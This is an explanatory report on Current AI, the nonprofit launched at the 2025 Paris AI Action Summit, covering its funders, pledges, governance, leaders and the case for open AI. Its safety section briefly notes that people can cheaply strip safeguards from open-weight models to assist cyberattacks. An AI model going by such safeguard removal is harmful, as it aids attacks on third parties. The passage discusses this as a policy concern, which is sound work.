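# Current AI: the public-interest AI partnership launched at the 2025 Paris summit

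## The launch, the backers and the money

Current AI is a nonprofit organisation that funds and builds open AI tools meant to serve the public. Governments, foundations and companies launched it as a partnership in Paris on 11 February 2025, with about $400 million in pledges. Martin Tisné founded it and chairs its board, and Ayah Bdeir has been chief executive since January 2026. It gives grants to groups working on datasets and tools for communities that the large AI companies serve badly. It also runs AI Potluck, which aims to make an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components, according to the project's *AI built and owned by the public*. In July 2026, The Next Web reported in *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* that Bdeir calls the long-term aim a "public option", meaning a free, open AI system that anyone could use alongside those of private companies.

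### The Paris summit and public-interest AI

Current AI was launched at the AI Action Summit, which France and India chaired jointly in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit had a broader programme than the two earlier ones in the series, at Bletchley Park in Britain and in Seoul, which had centred on safety. According to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, more than 100 countries sent representatives, and about 60 states adopted a closing declaration, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not join. The five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trustworthy AI, and global governance.

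Ten states endorsed a separate text, *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025). The charter lists what public-interest AI depends on: open public goods and infrastructure, an alternative to market concentration, democratic participation, enforced accountability, and environmental sustainability. It gives no one-sentence definition, and states that the public interest "manifests differently for different communities, countries, and contexts". A short definition that fits the list is AI that people build, fund or govern to serve the public rather than to earn a return for its owners.

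That definition depends on purpose and control, so openness alone does not satisfy it. A company might let anyone download its model's trained parameters to win customers for its paid products, but it alone would still decide whether to open the next model. The charter's endorsers made a similar point when they wrote that openness in AI depends largely on a few actors' decisions to partly open their models. The definition is also loose enough to allow money from Google, and a government could stretch it to cover most of what it already wanted to fund.

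### Who backed it, and what they promised

In Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), the launch release, the organisation sorted its backers into four groups.

| Group | Members | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Core partners (7) | AI Collaborative (the philanthropic organisation that Tisné heads), the French government, Google, the MacArthur Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Salesforce, the Ford Foundation | Funding, with no sum for any of them |
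| Country partners (9) | Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia, Switzerland | Support for the partnership and for public-interest AI |
| Supporters (5) | Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models), Instacart (grocery delivery), the Norrsken Foundation, and the AI developers Pleias and Sakana AI | Nothing specific |
| "Champions" (11) | Technology executives and investors, among them Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn | Their signatures on an open letter |

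The list's 32 entries represent 26 separate backers, because some of them overlap. France appears twice, as a core partner and as a country partner. Five of the eleven champions run or founded one of the five supporters. For instance, Clément Delangue leads Hugging Face, and Fidji Simo then led Instacart.

Only the core partners are clearly connected with the money, and even their role is described inconsistently. Google, MacArthur, McGovern and Salesforce are "other funders" in the copy of the press release hosted by the MacArthur Foundation, but "funders and partners" in the copy Current AI sent out over PR Newswire, so a company may have contributed something other than cash. Neither sentence mentions the Ford Foundation, though it is on the list of core partners. Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2025), counted it among the main philanthropic funders in *France, tech companies and philanthropies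 back $400 million foundation*.

Kahn also took the label "supporters" to suggest that those organisations had committed less money than the core partners. The release lists no amounts for them, and they may have given none. The open letter, published the weekend before the summit, called for AI "public goods". Current AI thanked the signatories for "expertise and insight". Kahn counted ten signatories, while Current AI counted eleven.

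The promises of the country partners are harder to establish, partly because the official documents disagree about who the partners were. The release lists nine states. *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* lists the same nine plus India. A footnote to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists nine "founding members" of a public-interest AI platform, including India but not Switzerland. Desmarais's Euronews roundup, *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit*, gave eleven states and named Slovakia, probably in mistake for Slovenia. India co-chaired the summit and endorsed the charter, yet Current AI did not list it as a partner.

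### Which states gave money

Two days before the launch, the news agency AFP reported, citing Current AI, that the $400 million would come from governments including France, Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria, as well as from companies and philanthropic organisations. Gulf News ran the story as *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership*.

AFP had some basis for it. The launch release opens by describing Current AI as a $400 million investment from the French government, AI Collaborative and "other leading governments", along with philanthropic and industry partners. But further down, it gives the same four countries that AFP named besides France as examples of the eight governments that had "committed to supporting the partnership and promoting AI in the public interest". Such support need not involve a payment. AFP was working from a statement by Current AI, and the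 likeliest explanation is that either the statement or AFP combined the investors and the supporting governments into one group.

The charter's endorsers undertook to uphold its values and to work on "identifying our contributions" by 30 June 2025, so the states among them had probably not fixed sums by 11 February. The charter refers to "a global initiative for AI in the public interest" without naming Current AI, so a government could endorse the charter without taking on any obligation to the new organisation.

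Later evidence about German and Moroccan funding is limited. BMZ's *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), the German development ministry's account of the summit, covers a $10 million investment in African languages by a different group of funders, including the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian governments, but does not mention Current AI. This is weak evidence that Germany did not contribute, since another German ministry could have paid. In July 2025 Current AI (2025) announced that it was deepening its partnership with Morocco, again without giving a sum.

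France is the only state for which a funding amount is public. The other eight may have promised money, data or staff time. The AFP report is not enough evidence to call Germany, Finland, Chile or Nigeria funders.

### The $400 million, France's share and the $2.5 billion target

Current AI called the $400 million an "investment", which is misleading because the backers expect no return. "They're not investors, they're funders," Bdeir said in 2026. Kahn called it an "initial endowment", a term that neither the release nor the MacArthur Foundation's announcement uses. Strictly, an endowment is capital that an institution keeps and invests so that it can live on the income, and a $400 million endowment would support far less spending each year than $400 million to give away. It is safer to read the figure as total pledges.

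The Next Web put the French government's share at €100 million. That is about $103 million, or 26% of the $400 million total, at the exchange rate Desmarais used in February 2025 ($400 million to €387 million). The other $297 million or so has no public breakdown. The MacArthur Foundation described itself as a founding partner in its announcement and repeated the $400 million total, but did not give its share. No figure is public for Google, Salesforce, Ford, McGovern or AI Collaborative. Kahn described AI Collaborative as part of the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, so some of the remainder presumably comes from his fortune.

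French public records do not establish the size of France's share. The Cour des comptes' 2025 audit of the national AI strategy mentions Current AI once, as a new international foundation created at the summit, and gives no sum for it. The audit does list €100 million for Pionniers de l'IA ("AI Pioneers"), a scheme that the research institute Inria and the public investment bank Bpifrance run to support ambitious applications of AI in strategic sectors, and this figure could easily be mistaken for France's share in Current AI.

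In May 2026 the General Secretariat for Investment, which runs the France 2030 investment plan, announced in *France 2030* (2026) that the third phase of AI Pioneers was starting "in strategic partnership with Current AI". The next sentence of the announcement refers to a "potential collaboration", which sounds less settled, and the announcement gives no sum. France may intend to route some of its contribution through the scheme, but neither document records such a plan. The €100 million may still have a budget line that the auditors did not mention, since they were reviewing a domestic strategy and money for an international foundation could sit in a different ministry's budget.

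The longer-term target is $2.5 billion. The MacArthur Foundation described this as the total that the partnership hoped to reach within five years, so the first $400 million counts towards it. The arithmetic is simple:

$400 million ÷ $2,500 million = 16%

That left $2.1 billion to raise by early 2030, an average of $420 million a year, slightly more than Current AI raised at its launch.

There has been little public sign of progress since then. Current AI described itself as "backed by over $400 million" in July 2025, and The Next Web gave total commitments as above $400 million in July 2026. By then, 17 months of the five years (28%) had passed, and steady fundraising would have brought in about $700 million. To reach the target on schedule from that point, Current AI would need nearly $50 million a month in new commitments. Fundraising is seldom steady, and one large government could raise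 the total substantially. But by early December 2026 no new funder had publicly come forward, and no backer had publicly withdrawn. The Next Web named DeepMind as a backer where the launch list has Google, but DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, so it is not an additional donor. Sakana AI, which agreed in 2026 to work with Current AI on open AI for the Japanese language and for communities in the Global South, was already on the list of supporters.

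### How the sum compares with private investment

$400 million is a large sum for a new charity but a small one by the AI industry's standards. In a television interview shortly before the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. By Desmarais's conversion, Current AI's commitments were worth about 0.36% of that. The full $2.5 billion, if it arrived, would be a little over 2%. Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, alone promised €20 billion, about fifty times what all of Current AI's backers had pledged together. A group of investors and companies led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst also announced a plan to invest €150 billion in European AI over five years.

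These sums are also announcements, and they pay for different things. The Cour des comptes noted that the €109 billion was mainly for data centres and computing capacity, which investors build expecting to earn their money back. A grant for a speech dataset in a language with few commercial users costs a tiny fraction of a data centre, and it may be worth more to the people who speak that language. The ratio suggests that Current AI cannot match private companies in computing power, but it is a poor guide to how much good the organisation can do. Tisné told Kahn at the launch that data was the real bottleneck for public-interest work and that the foundation would favour smaller models built for particular uses, though its budget left little alternative.

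### Promised, paid and spent

Backers have promised Current AI $400 million, but there is no public figure for how much it has received. The Next Web wrote that France "seeded" the organisation with its €100 million, which sounds like a completed payment, but gave no payment date or schedule. Backers commonly pay multi-year pledges in instalments, so a large gap between promises and receipts in the second year would be normal.

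France's record on AI funding gives some reason for caution about announced sums. For the second phase of its national strategy, from 2023 to 2025, the state budgeted €1.1 billion, a third less than it had first announced. By 30 June 2025 only 35% of that had been paid out, which the Cour des comptes attributed to the slow start of most of the schemes. Those figures cover domestic programmes, and Current AI's share may have been paid out faster.

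Spending is the best documented of the three, and it is small. Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the launch. They totalled $3.2 million, or 0.8% of the $400 million, and went to four organisations working in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Total spending must be higher, because Current AI also pays staff and has worked on its own products, but it has not published those costs.

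## Who governs Current AI, and Martin Tisné's record

### The board and the chief executive

Current AI had no chief executive for almost all of its first year. It announced an interim committee on 13 May 2025 and began looking for an "initial CEO" on 16 July. The nonprofit data.org carried the job advertisement, *CEO*, which set a deadline of 18 August. Bdeir did not start until January 2026, and the delay probably explains much of the sixteen-month wait for the first grants.

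Tisné now chairs the board, which seems to be an active role. Current AI wanted a chief executive who would work with the chair and the board on governance, and with the chair and the programme leads on raising money. A chair who also raises funds has more say in what an organisation does than one who does little more than supervise the chief executive, because he knows what the funders will pay for.

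In August 2026, eighteen months after its launch, Current AI had a board of some kind but did not yet regard it as a formal one. According to its *Chief Operating Officer* (2026), a job advertisement dated 20 August, the new executive would "support the transition to a formal Board of Directors", help design the board's processes and reporting, and turn "Board direction" into operating plans. Neither advertisement names any board members.

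Sources also disagree about Current AI's legal form. Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a Paris think tank that has published Tisné's work, calls it an association in his biography. The Cour des comptes called it an international foundation. Current AI usually calls itself a public-private partnership, which describes who takes part but not its legal form. "Association" is the most likely answer, since contributors usually supply or approve their own biographies.

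Whether Current AI is a foundation or an association affects who controls it. In French law, a foundation consists of money or property that its founders permanently give up for a public purpose. An association is an agreement between two or more people to pursue an aim other than sharing profits, and its statutes set out who the members are and what they vote on. If Current AI is a French association, its members can probably choose the board and remove the chair, so control would depend heavily on whether those members are the funders, a few founders or a wider group. A French association that receives more than €153,000 a year in public subsidies must also publish audited accounts, which for Current AI would show how much of France's reported €100 million had arrived.

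Current AI's legal form may soon change. Its office is in Paris, and it expects the chief operating officer to help it move "toward international organisation status in France". States usually set up international organisations by treaty, as they did UNESCO, and control them as members. The host country exempts them from some taxes and lawsuits. That status would give governments more power over Current AI, and might leave the foundations and companies as donors without a vote. But Current AI did not describe the legal route, and it may be seeking a less ambitious status.

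### What the funders can decide

The funders have influence through their money, whatever votes they have. Current AI advertised for a chief executive to run an operation "accountable to funders and regulators". The chief operating officer's advertised duties include preparing budgets, governance structures and reports for funders, and making sure the organisation complies with donors' requirements. A backer that pays its pledge in instalments could withhold the next one if it disliked a report. Neither advertisement explains how the board divides its votes, or whether funding Current AI entitles a donor to a seat.

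Some of the money may stay under the funders' direct control. Current AI wrote in a job advertisement that its chief operating officer would oversee "$400M+ in public and philanthropic funding (direct and aligned)". It did not define these terms or split the total between them, but in philanthropy "aligned" funding usually means money that a donor spends itself on projects that fit a shared plan. If Current AI means the same, part of the $400 million will never pass through its accounts. France's AI Pioneers scheme would fit this description. This would also help explain why Current AI's own grants have been so small.

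In a mid-2026 podcast interview, which Graham published as *Open Source Is Mischief*, Bdeir described Current AI as "a tech company, and a philanthropy, and a government organization at once". She was sure the work needed all three, but said the combination "creates complexity" in operations. A technology company can change its plans in a week, while a government that gives public money will want to know in advance how the recipient will spend it and to see records afterwards. Bdeir said governments have to keep up with the pace of AI, which had made it easier to bring such different partners together.

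Governments may well feel that pressure, but Current AI still has a lot of administration for what it called "a small international team" in an advertisement for an executive assistant. The chief operating officer's job covers about ten senior functions, including legal affairs, compliance, donor relations and government relations. Some of this work arises because Current AI takes money from several governments and foundations that each want their own reports.

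### Tisné's career before Current AI

Tisné has spent most of his career setting up coalitions of governments, funders and campaigners, usually to make institutions publish more information. An early one was Publish What You Fund, which dates from September 2008 and campaigns for donors to disclose where their foreign aid goes. The organisation's *The Story of Aid Transparency* attributes its founding to an unnamed group of people working on governance, aid and access to information. An account published by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, names Tisné as the founder and credits Karin Christiansen with bringing new energy and campaigning skills. *Martin Tisné*, a biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, describes him as a "co-founder", which fits both accounts.

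In the same month, a group of donors including the World Bank, the European Commission and the British and German governments launched the International Aid Transparency Initiative, and Publish What You Fund agreed to support its work on a common data standard. From 2012 the campaign ranked the largest aid agencies by how much they disclosed. By Publish What You Fund's own assessment, this index had a significant effect on the quantity and quality of the data that agencies publish, but the assessment does not cover the aid itself. According to the Center for Global Development's account, everyone involved knew that transparency would not improve aid by itself.

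In March 2025, a month after Current AI's launch, Publish What You Fund announced that it had cancelled the 2026 index for lack of funds. Tisné was no longer running it, so this is hardly a mark against him. But it shows that even a respected public good used for more than a decade can lose its funding, which is a warning for Current AI because it also depends on donors who can lose interest.

His largest project was the Open Government Partnership, whose member governments promise specific steps towards openness. According to the partnership's biography, *Martin Tisné*, he developed it while directing the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, a group of donors, and helped to found it in 2010 and 2011. He then held a civil-society seat on its steering committee until 2016. Other biographies say he founded it "alongside the Obama White House", but the partnership's own wording is safer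 to rely on. Membership had reached 65 by 2014, according to OKFestival's conference biography, *Martin Tisné*, and later passed 70 countries. These numbers show that he could help persuade governments to join, but not how many became more open as a result.

Tisné also co-founded Integrity Watch Afghanistan, an anti-corruption group, and initiated the International Open Data Charter, a set of principles for publishing government data. By then he worked for Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisations. *Martin Tisné*, an entry in The Org's staff directory, lists him at Omidyar Network from 2012 to 2018, first as policy director and then as an investment partner. It lists him from October 2018 at Luminate, another Omidyar organisation, where he led the work on data and digital rights. He joined the British government's AI Council in 2019.

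Tisné became chief executive of AI Collaborative in November 2023. According to Paris Peace Forum's *Martin Tisné*, the organisation aims to help regulate AI in line with democratic values and give the public a voice in that regulation. It started with $30 million from Omidyar Network, according to *AI Collaborative* on InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups. If that is right, Current AI's announced commitments are about thirteen times that amount.

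Computer Weekly called Tisné a key organiser of the summit where Current AI was launched. On Bluesky, Tisné (2025) gave his title as "Thematic Envoy, Public Interest AI", so he was probably in charge of that theme in the summit's programme. He told Computer Weekly that the aim was a financial vehicle that would provide "a North Star for public financing of critical efforts", for example in healthcare.

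Tisné's record suited him to the first half of Current AI's task, which was to bring governments, foundations and companies into one partnership. It is much less informative about the second half, which is to make technology that people choose to use. The Open Government Partnership could succeed by its own standards if governments made promises and kept them, but a chatbot also has to compete with ChatGPT for users.

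Tisné's record also provides a standard for judging Current AI. Publish What You Fund, the campaign he co-founded, asks aid donors to disclose their individual activities so that outsiders can trace the money. Most of Current AI's commitments still have no public breakdown. Some backers may have asked for confidentiality, but an aid agency might give the same reason, and the campaign exists to press agencies to disclose anyway.

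### His argument about data and consent

While he was at Luminate, Tisné also wrote about data rights. In *The Data Delusion* (2020), an essay for Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, he argued that the harm from data is often collective, so laws built around individual consent cannot prevent it. A company can collect information from people who agree to share it, find that those with a certain characteristic tend to behave in a certain way, and apply that finding to everyone with the characteristic, including people who refused to share anything. For example, if a car insurer learns from willing customers that drivers on late shifts have more accidents, it can charge a nurse more because of her job title, even if she refused to install its tracking app.

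An example that Bdeir gave in 2026 is a good test of the argument. She told a reporter, in remarks that The Next Web quoted, that missionaries' Bible translations in some Indigenous languages become training data before the communities have agreed to anything. If an AI developer did ask for consent first, it would ask whoever owned the translation, and the owner could agree without exposing anyone's private information. A model that learned the language mainly from that text might still use a missionary's vocabulary with everyone and handle everyday speech badly. No speaker could have prevented this by withholding personal data, because the developer did not need any.

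Individual consent therefore fails here, as Tisné's argument implies. A collective right would work better, but somebody would have to exercise it. If a council of elders refuses the developer, a young speaker who wants a chatbot in her language loses out, and she may never have had a vote. The argument also does not fit some harms. When a clinic leaks one patient's file, the leak mostly harms that patient, and individual rights are the natural remedy. Tisné's claim is strongest when systems draw conclusions about groups, which is most of what language models do with a small language.

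### Ayah Bdeir

Unlike Tisné, Bdeir has a background in making and selling technology. She studied at the American University of Beirut and the MIT Media Lab, and in 2008 made the first prototype of littleBits, small electronic blocks that snap together with magnets. She intended them for designers, but children took to them at once. She founded a company in 2011 to sell them. According to her own *Biography*, it earned more than $150 million over its lifetime and reached 20,000 schools before Sphero, which makes educational robots, bought it in 2019. She also co-wrote the first definition of open-source hardware, meaning devices whose designs anyone may study, change and build. She then led AI strategy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. According to an earlier version of her *Biography*, she worked across Mozilla's foundation, main company, investment fund and AI subsidiary. Her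 time there is useful preparation for Current AI, which also combines a charity with a technology business. But littleBits had customers who paid for its product, whereas Current AI has to win over donors and users separately.

### Overlapping roles

Tisné founded Current AI and now chairs its board. He also heads AI Collaborative, which was one of its funders, and helped organise the summit for the French government, which was another.

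There are good reasons for some of this. New charities often have a major donor on the board. Somebody also had to persuade the first backers to act together, and a founder with no ties to any of them would have struggled to do that in time for the summit. The donor's and the charity's interests also partly overlap, since AI Collaborative presumably wants its money to do some good.

The two roles of Current AI's chair could conflict in particular decisions. If AI Collaborative were late with a payment or wanted to attach a condition to it, he would be on both sides of the negotiation. If an AI Collaborative grantee applied to Current AI, he would have a reason to favour it, because its success would reflect well on both of his organisations. Even if he didn't favour it, an applicant who lost to it could reasonably wonder whether the contest had been fair.

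His other connections are looser. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists him on the board of that nonprofit, which brings AI companies together with researchers and campaigners. Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation and Helen King of Google DeepMind are also on the board, so people from three of Current AI's seven core partners already meet there, which is ordinary in a small field. There is also an indirect financial link to the AI company Anthropic. According to Milken Institute's *Mike Kubzansky*, a biography of Omidyar Network's chief executive, Kubzansky led a group of philanthropies that invested in Anthropic in 2024. AI Collaborative is a separate initiative and Tisné is not named as an investor, but one part of the Omidyar family of organisations has helped finance a leading private AI company while another funds an alternative to such companies.

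Google's position is odder, because Current AI presents its work as an alternative to AI that a few large companies control. Bdeir's answer that the backers are funders, not investors, addresses the worry about profit but not influence. A funder can decline to renew a grant, and Current AI needs another $2.1 billion, so it has good reason to keep its existing donors content.

That influence would matter most where Current AI's work overlaps with Google's business. Some of the first grants went towards tools for auditing AI systems. If one of these tools revealed a serious fault in a Google model, Current AI would have to decide how widely to publicise it. Current AI also needs computing power, which Google sells, so Google's donation could return to it through a cloud contract. The chief operating officer's duties include overseeing procurement for "transparency, and ethical sourcing", but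 the advertisement did not explain how Current AI would treat a bid from one of its own funders.

Google may benefit from Current AI even without any influence over it. If Current AI pays for an open speech dataset in a language that Google's products handle badly, and the licence allows commercial use, Google can train on it like anyone else. Speakers of that language might then get both a public tool and a better commercial one. But this weakens the idea that open data alone will shift power away from large companies, since they have the most computing power to exploit it.

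France, the largest funder whose share is public, also has its own interests. Bdeir described the aim as a vision for AI "not governed by any one country or any one company". But President Macron, in a statement Kahn quoted at the launch, said Current AI would help develop "our own" AI ecosystem. A project can serve both purposes for a while, since a dataset or safety tool made in Paris is useful elsewhere. The two would conflict if Current AI had to choose between a French supplier and a better or cheaper foreign one.

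In its launch release, Current AI (2025) made accountability one of its aims, with "robust frameworks for transparency, auditing, and public engagement" for AI systems. Now that it has a formal board, it could apply the same idea to itself by adopting charities' standard practices for handling such conflicts of interest. Charities publish a register of board members' interests, and a member with an interest in a decision leaves the room before the vote. Tisné would then leave before any vote on AI Collaborative's money or its grantees. A Google representative, if the board has one, would leave before votes on audits of Google's models and contracts for computing power.

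## The stated aims and the case for open AI

### Data, openness and accountability

At its launch, Current AI promised to work in three areas: data, openness and accountability. To illustrate all three, suppose a clinic in western Kenya wants an AI assistant that answers pregnant women's questions in Dholuo, a language with little online text.

The clinic's first problem is a lack of data. Language models learn mostly from text that developers collect online, which typically includes very little of how Dholuo speakers describe their symptoms. Helpline recordings and clinic notes may contain better material, but developers cannot access it and much of it is private. Current AI proposed to widen access to "high-value, locally relevant datasets" in fields such as media, healthcare and education. Here, it might pay nurses and translators to record, transcribe and anonymise several thousand questions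 and answers. Any developer could then use them to improve a model's Dholuo, even if supporting the language would never earn a company much money.

Openness would make the clinic less dependent on its supplier, which might raise its prices or drop Dholuo. Current AI proposed to invest in open standards, tools and infrastructure. With a common format for the recordings and free software to run the assistant, the clinic could change suppliers without starting again.

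The third area, accountability, covers mistakes that nobody at the clinic would notice. Current AI proposed to support auditing and public engagement, and to develop ways of measuring AI's social and environmental effects. An auditor could ask the assistant the same hundred questions in English and in Dholuo about a severe headache late in pregnancy, which can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. The assistant should send the woman to hospital in either language. If it did so 95 times in English but only 70 times in Dholuo, the clinic would know not to rely on it yet.

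These aims can conflict because the most useful health data is often the least safe to publish. Tisné told Kahn that governments would have to release such data in "a secure and privacy-preserving way", but Current AI did not explain at the launch how governments would do this.

### Open-weight and fully open models

People use "open" for two different kinds of model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine the model's answers. Anyone can then download the weights, run the model and adapt it. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training data, or the means to rebuild it, along with the code and the method.

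The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026) classed Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek as open-weight. Its fully open group included Olmo, from the American institute AI2, and Apertus, a Swiss model that the centre helped develop. Current AI later chose Apertus for Alpha Chat, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. The centre listed Google and Mistral, which both have ties to Current AI, as both closed and open-weight developers because they release the weights of some models but not others.

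With an open-weight model, the clinic could run the assistant on its own computer and train it further on the new recordings. But it would need a fully open model to find out whether the Dholuo in its original training data came mainly from a Bible translation. Few developers release fully open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

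### Tisné's argument at the launch

To support his claim that data was the real bottleneck, Tisné told Kahn that much of the data needed to help cure cancer or analyse government policies is not on the internet. Governments hold some of it and could create more that private companies cannot. This is a good reason to include governments in the partnership, because a company rich enough to buy more chips still cannot simply buy a country's patient records.

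He favoured smaller models for particular uses because they take less energy to train and run, and because developers can more easily make sure they do not discriminate. The energy argument is solid. The safety argument holds for narrow tasks, but smaller models tend to store less information, and patients ask questions that developers did not expect.

His third argument was about timing. He said, "The market is at a juncture where it could go either way," meaning AI could concentrate power in a few firms with proprietary models or spread through open ones.

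By September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on a leading index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open source but drew here on outside rankings. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. These figures exclude direct use of ChatGPT, so they overstate open models' share of all use. Still, open models had spread widely before Current AI had spent much money. The case for Current AI therefore depends more on who makes open models and whom they serve than on whether they will exist.

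### The essay on non-aligned AI

Tisné made a more political argument in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), an essay for the journal Grand Continent before that February's AI summit in Delhi. He took "Non Aligned" from the Non-Aligned Movement, the countries that tried to stay neutral in the Cold War. The term is unrelated to "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

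His argument starts from the AI stack, which he divided into infrastructure, models, data and applications. Almost no country can control all four layers, because doing so costs too much and the technology, expertise and energy are unevenly spread. Only the United States and China could aspire to that control. Yet every country needs AI that fits its own history, culture and public services.

He proposed that the other countries share a stack and adapt it. Addressing "middle powers", he wrote that France, Germany, Nigeria, India and Morocco have more in common on AI than divides them. Companies and civil society would join them. Each state would sort the parts of the stack into those it must and can control at home, those it can accept buying abroad, and those that everyone should open. As a guide to what to open, he cited *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant,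 François and colleagues, 2024), which Bdeir co-wrote.

This depends on Tisné's unusual definition of sovereignty as resilience. In his view, a country is safer when it depends less on the choices of a few actors, even if it owns few of the parts. He thought governments paid too much attention to data centres. Research towards a cure for breast cancer, for example, would need data on patients' treatment and probably their genes. Patients will share this data only if they trust that insurers, lenders and employers cannot use it against them, and building a data centre would not create that trust.

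He also argued that models are becoming commodities. The very best differ in important ways, but for most public uses the product matters more than the model inside it. Mozilla's figures broadly support him, with the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones.

Tisné listed three requirements: platforms such as Current AI, investment in open source and data, and new forms of cooperation between states. He thought the first two were available. Cooperation is the hardest, and he did not explain who would pay for the shared parts or settle disagreements about them. France has a commercial AI developer in Mistral and gains when other countries buy from it, while Nigeria would mostly be a buyer. Both would benefit from depending less on the United States and China, but their interests may differ over what replaces them.

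### Bdeir's three premises

Bdeir's case for openness is more about people than states. In Graham's transcript of the podcast interview, she gives three premises. The first is that technology affects every part of life, so its designers should take everyone into account, and openness lets people outside Silicon Valley contribute. The second is that AI grew out of decades of open-source work, so companies are wrong to take those gains and close them off. The third is that technology is imperfect, and people need to examine it when it fails, especially when police forces, immigration departments or armies use it.

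The second premise is the weakest. Drug companies also build on public research, and few people conclude that the companies must give away every drug, though they may owe the public something. The third is much stronger, but it supports letting people inspect a system, which a company could allow without letting everyone download it.

Bdeir did not expect these arguments to win over buyers. "We can't sell openness for its safety values on its own," she said, and compared openness with littleBits, which sold as fun and taught children electronics along the way. She thinks the selling point is now resilience and sovereignty, because many governments worry that political decisions in the United States will affect the technology companies they rely on. She added that Current AI was helping to create this demand, so her account of what governments want is partly a sales pitch.

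Promoting openness this way also carries a risk. A government that runs its own copy of an open model no longer depends on a foreign company, but its citizens may have no more control than before. The government could use the model to watch them without having to let anyone audit the results. Openness gives power to whoever runs the model, so the public benefits only if it can hold that operator to account.

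### From grants to a public option

At first Current AI presented itself mainly as a funder. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*, it "will fund" work in the three areas. In July 2025 Current AI still said its purpose was to "fund open infrastructure, trusted data, & people-first tools".

By mid-2026, Bdeir said Current AI's mission was to "build and orchestrate the public-interest AI stack", from hardware to applications. Under her "fund, build, bridge" strategy, Current AI gives grants, assembles the stack with partners, and connects separate projects into a movement. She is particularly interested in hardware, and argued in *Why AI hardware needs to be open* that devices designed in secret and sold as sealed boxes reduce people to consumers. The Next Web quoted her description of the goal to a reporter: "Like the World Wide Web, available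 to anyone, for free."

The change follows from Tisné's argument. If most of the value is in the product, a funder that pays only for datasets leaves the most important part to companies. But the change also makes failure more likely, because one bad layer can ruin a chatbot, while a good speech dataset is useful even if every other grant fails.

### The safety objection

Critics have directed the main safety objection at open-weight AI in general, not at Current AI. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission to the EU by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes the weights, because copies spread beyond anyone's control. It also argues that users with little expertise can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, so that it will help with a cyberattack, for instance. Thousands of models altered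 in this way are available on Hugging Face, one of Current AI's supporters. A company that keeps its model closed can block a user or fix a fault for everyone at once. Fully open models face the same objection, since their developers publish the weights too.

An open model is also resilient because nobody can take it back. A ministry with its own copy can keep using it whatever the US government decides, although a criminal with a copy can do the same.

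Defenders of openness reply that outsiders cannot properly examine a closed system. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University hosted in November 2024. It argues that openness allows independent scrutiny and lets developers keep control of their own safety tools. It also acknowledges serious gaps, including a shortage of safety tests in many languages and weak defences for AI agents against malicious instructions. Bdeir was one of the report's three lead authors, but she had not yet joined Current AI, so the report does not represent the organisation's position.

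The reply is right about closed systems, but it does not justify publishing every model. A company can give vetted researchers deep access while keeping the weights private. And if researchers find a fault in an open model, the developer cannot correct the copies that people already have. Both the Centre for Future Generations and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) propose that developers release a model more openly the better they can demonstrate its safety. A small model for Dholuo-speaking patients would probably pass such a test easily, but one that could help a novice make a biological weapon should not.

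The objection has limited force against Current AI's work so far, because the partnership has mostly paid for data and tools and built on models that others had already released. This has added little to what a criminal can download, but that would change if it paid for much more capable open models. Its data work also needs care, because it wants to open up data and lists science among its priorities. The think tank suggested that in fields such as biosecurity, specialised datasets may be harder to obtain than models, and therefore easier to control. Data on what makes a virus spread faster might help a terrorist, though recordings of pregnant women's questions would not.

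Current AI does not appear to have published any position on dangerous capabilities. It listed "trust and safety" among its concerns at the launch, and Tisné wrote in his Grand Continent essay of the need to "rein in" AI development in places, but he did not say where. In 2026 Current AI also published a map of open-source AI projects. According to its announcement, reposted by the blog beSpacific, it rated the projects on openness, capability and adoption, but not safety. Before the need arises, Current AI should write a short policy on which models and datasets it would refuse to fund, since doing so would take little effort.

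### Whether openness spreads power

Even if open models were perfectly safe, they might do little to weaken the largest companies. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that a model, unlike ordinary software, needs a lot of computing power, further training and oversight before it is useful, which only a few actors can provide. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power and the EU 5–6%, according to the Centre for Future Generations. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers named infrastructure and computing costs as a difficulty, more than named any other.

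Large companies can also gain from openness. AI Now Institute's *The Openness Imperative* (2024) warned that openness could give their further consolidation a "fake veneer of positivity". *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) pointed to a July 2026 letter in favour of open weights whose first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia sells AI chips and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both can earn more when other people run free models, though this does not make the letter wrong.

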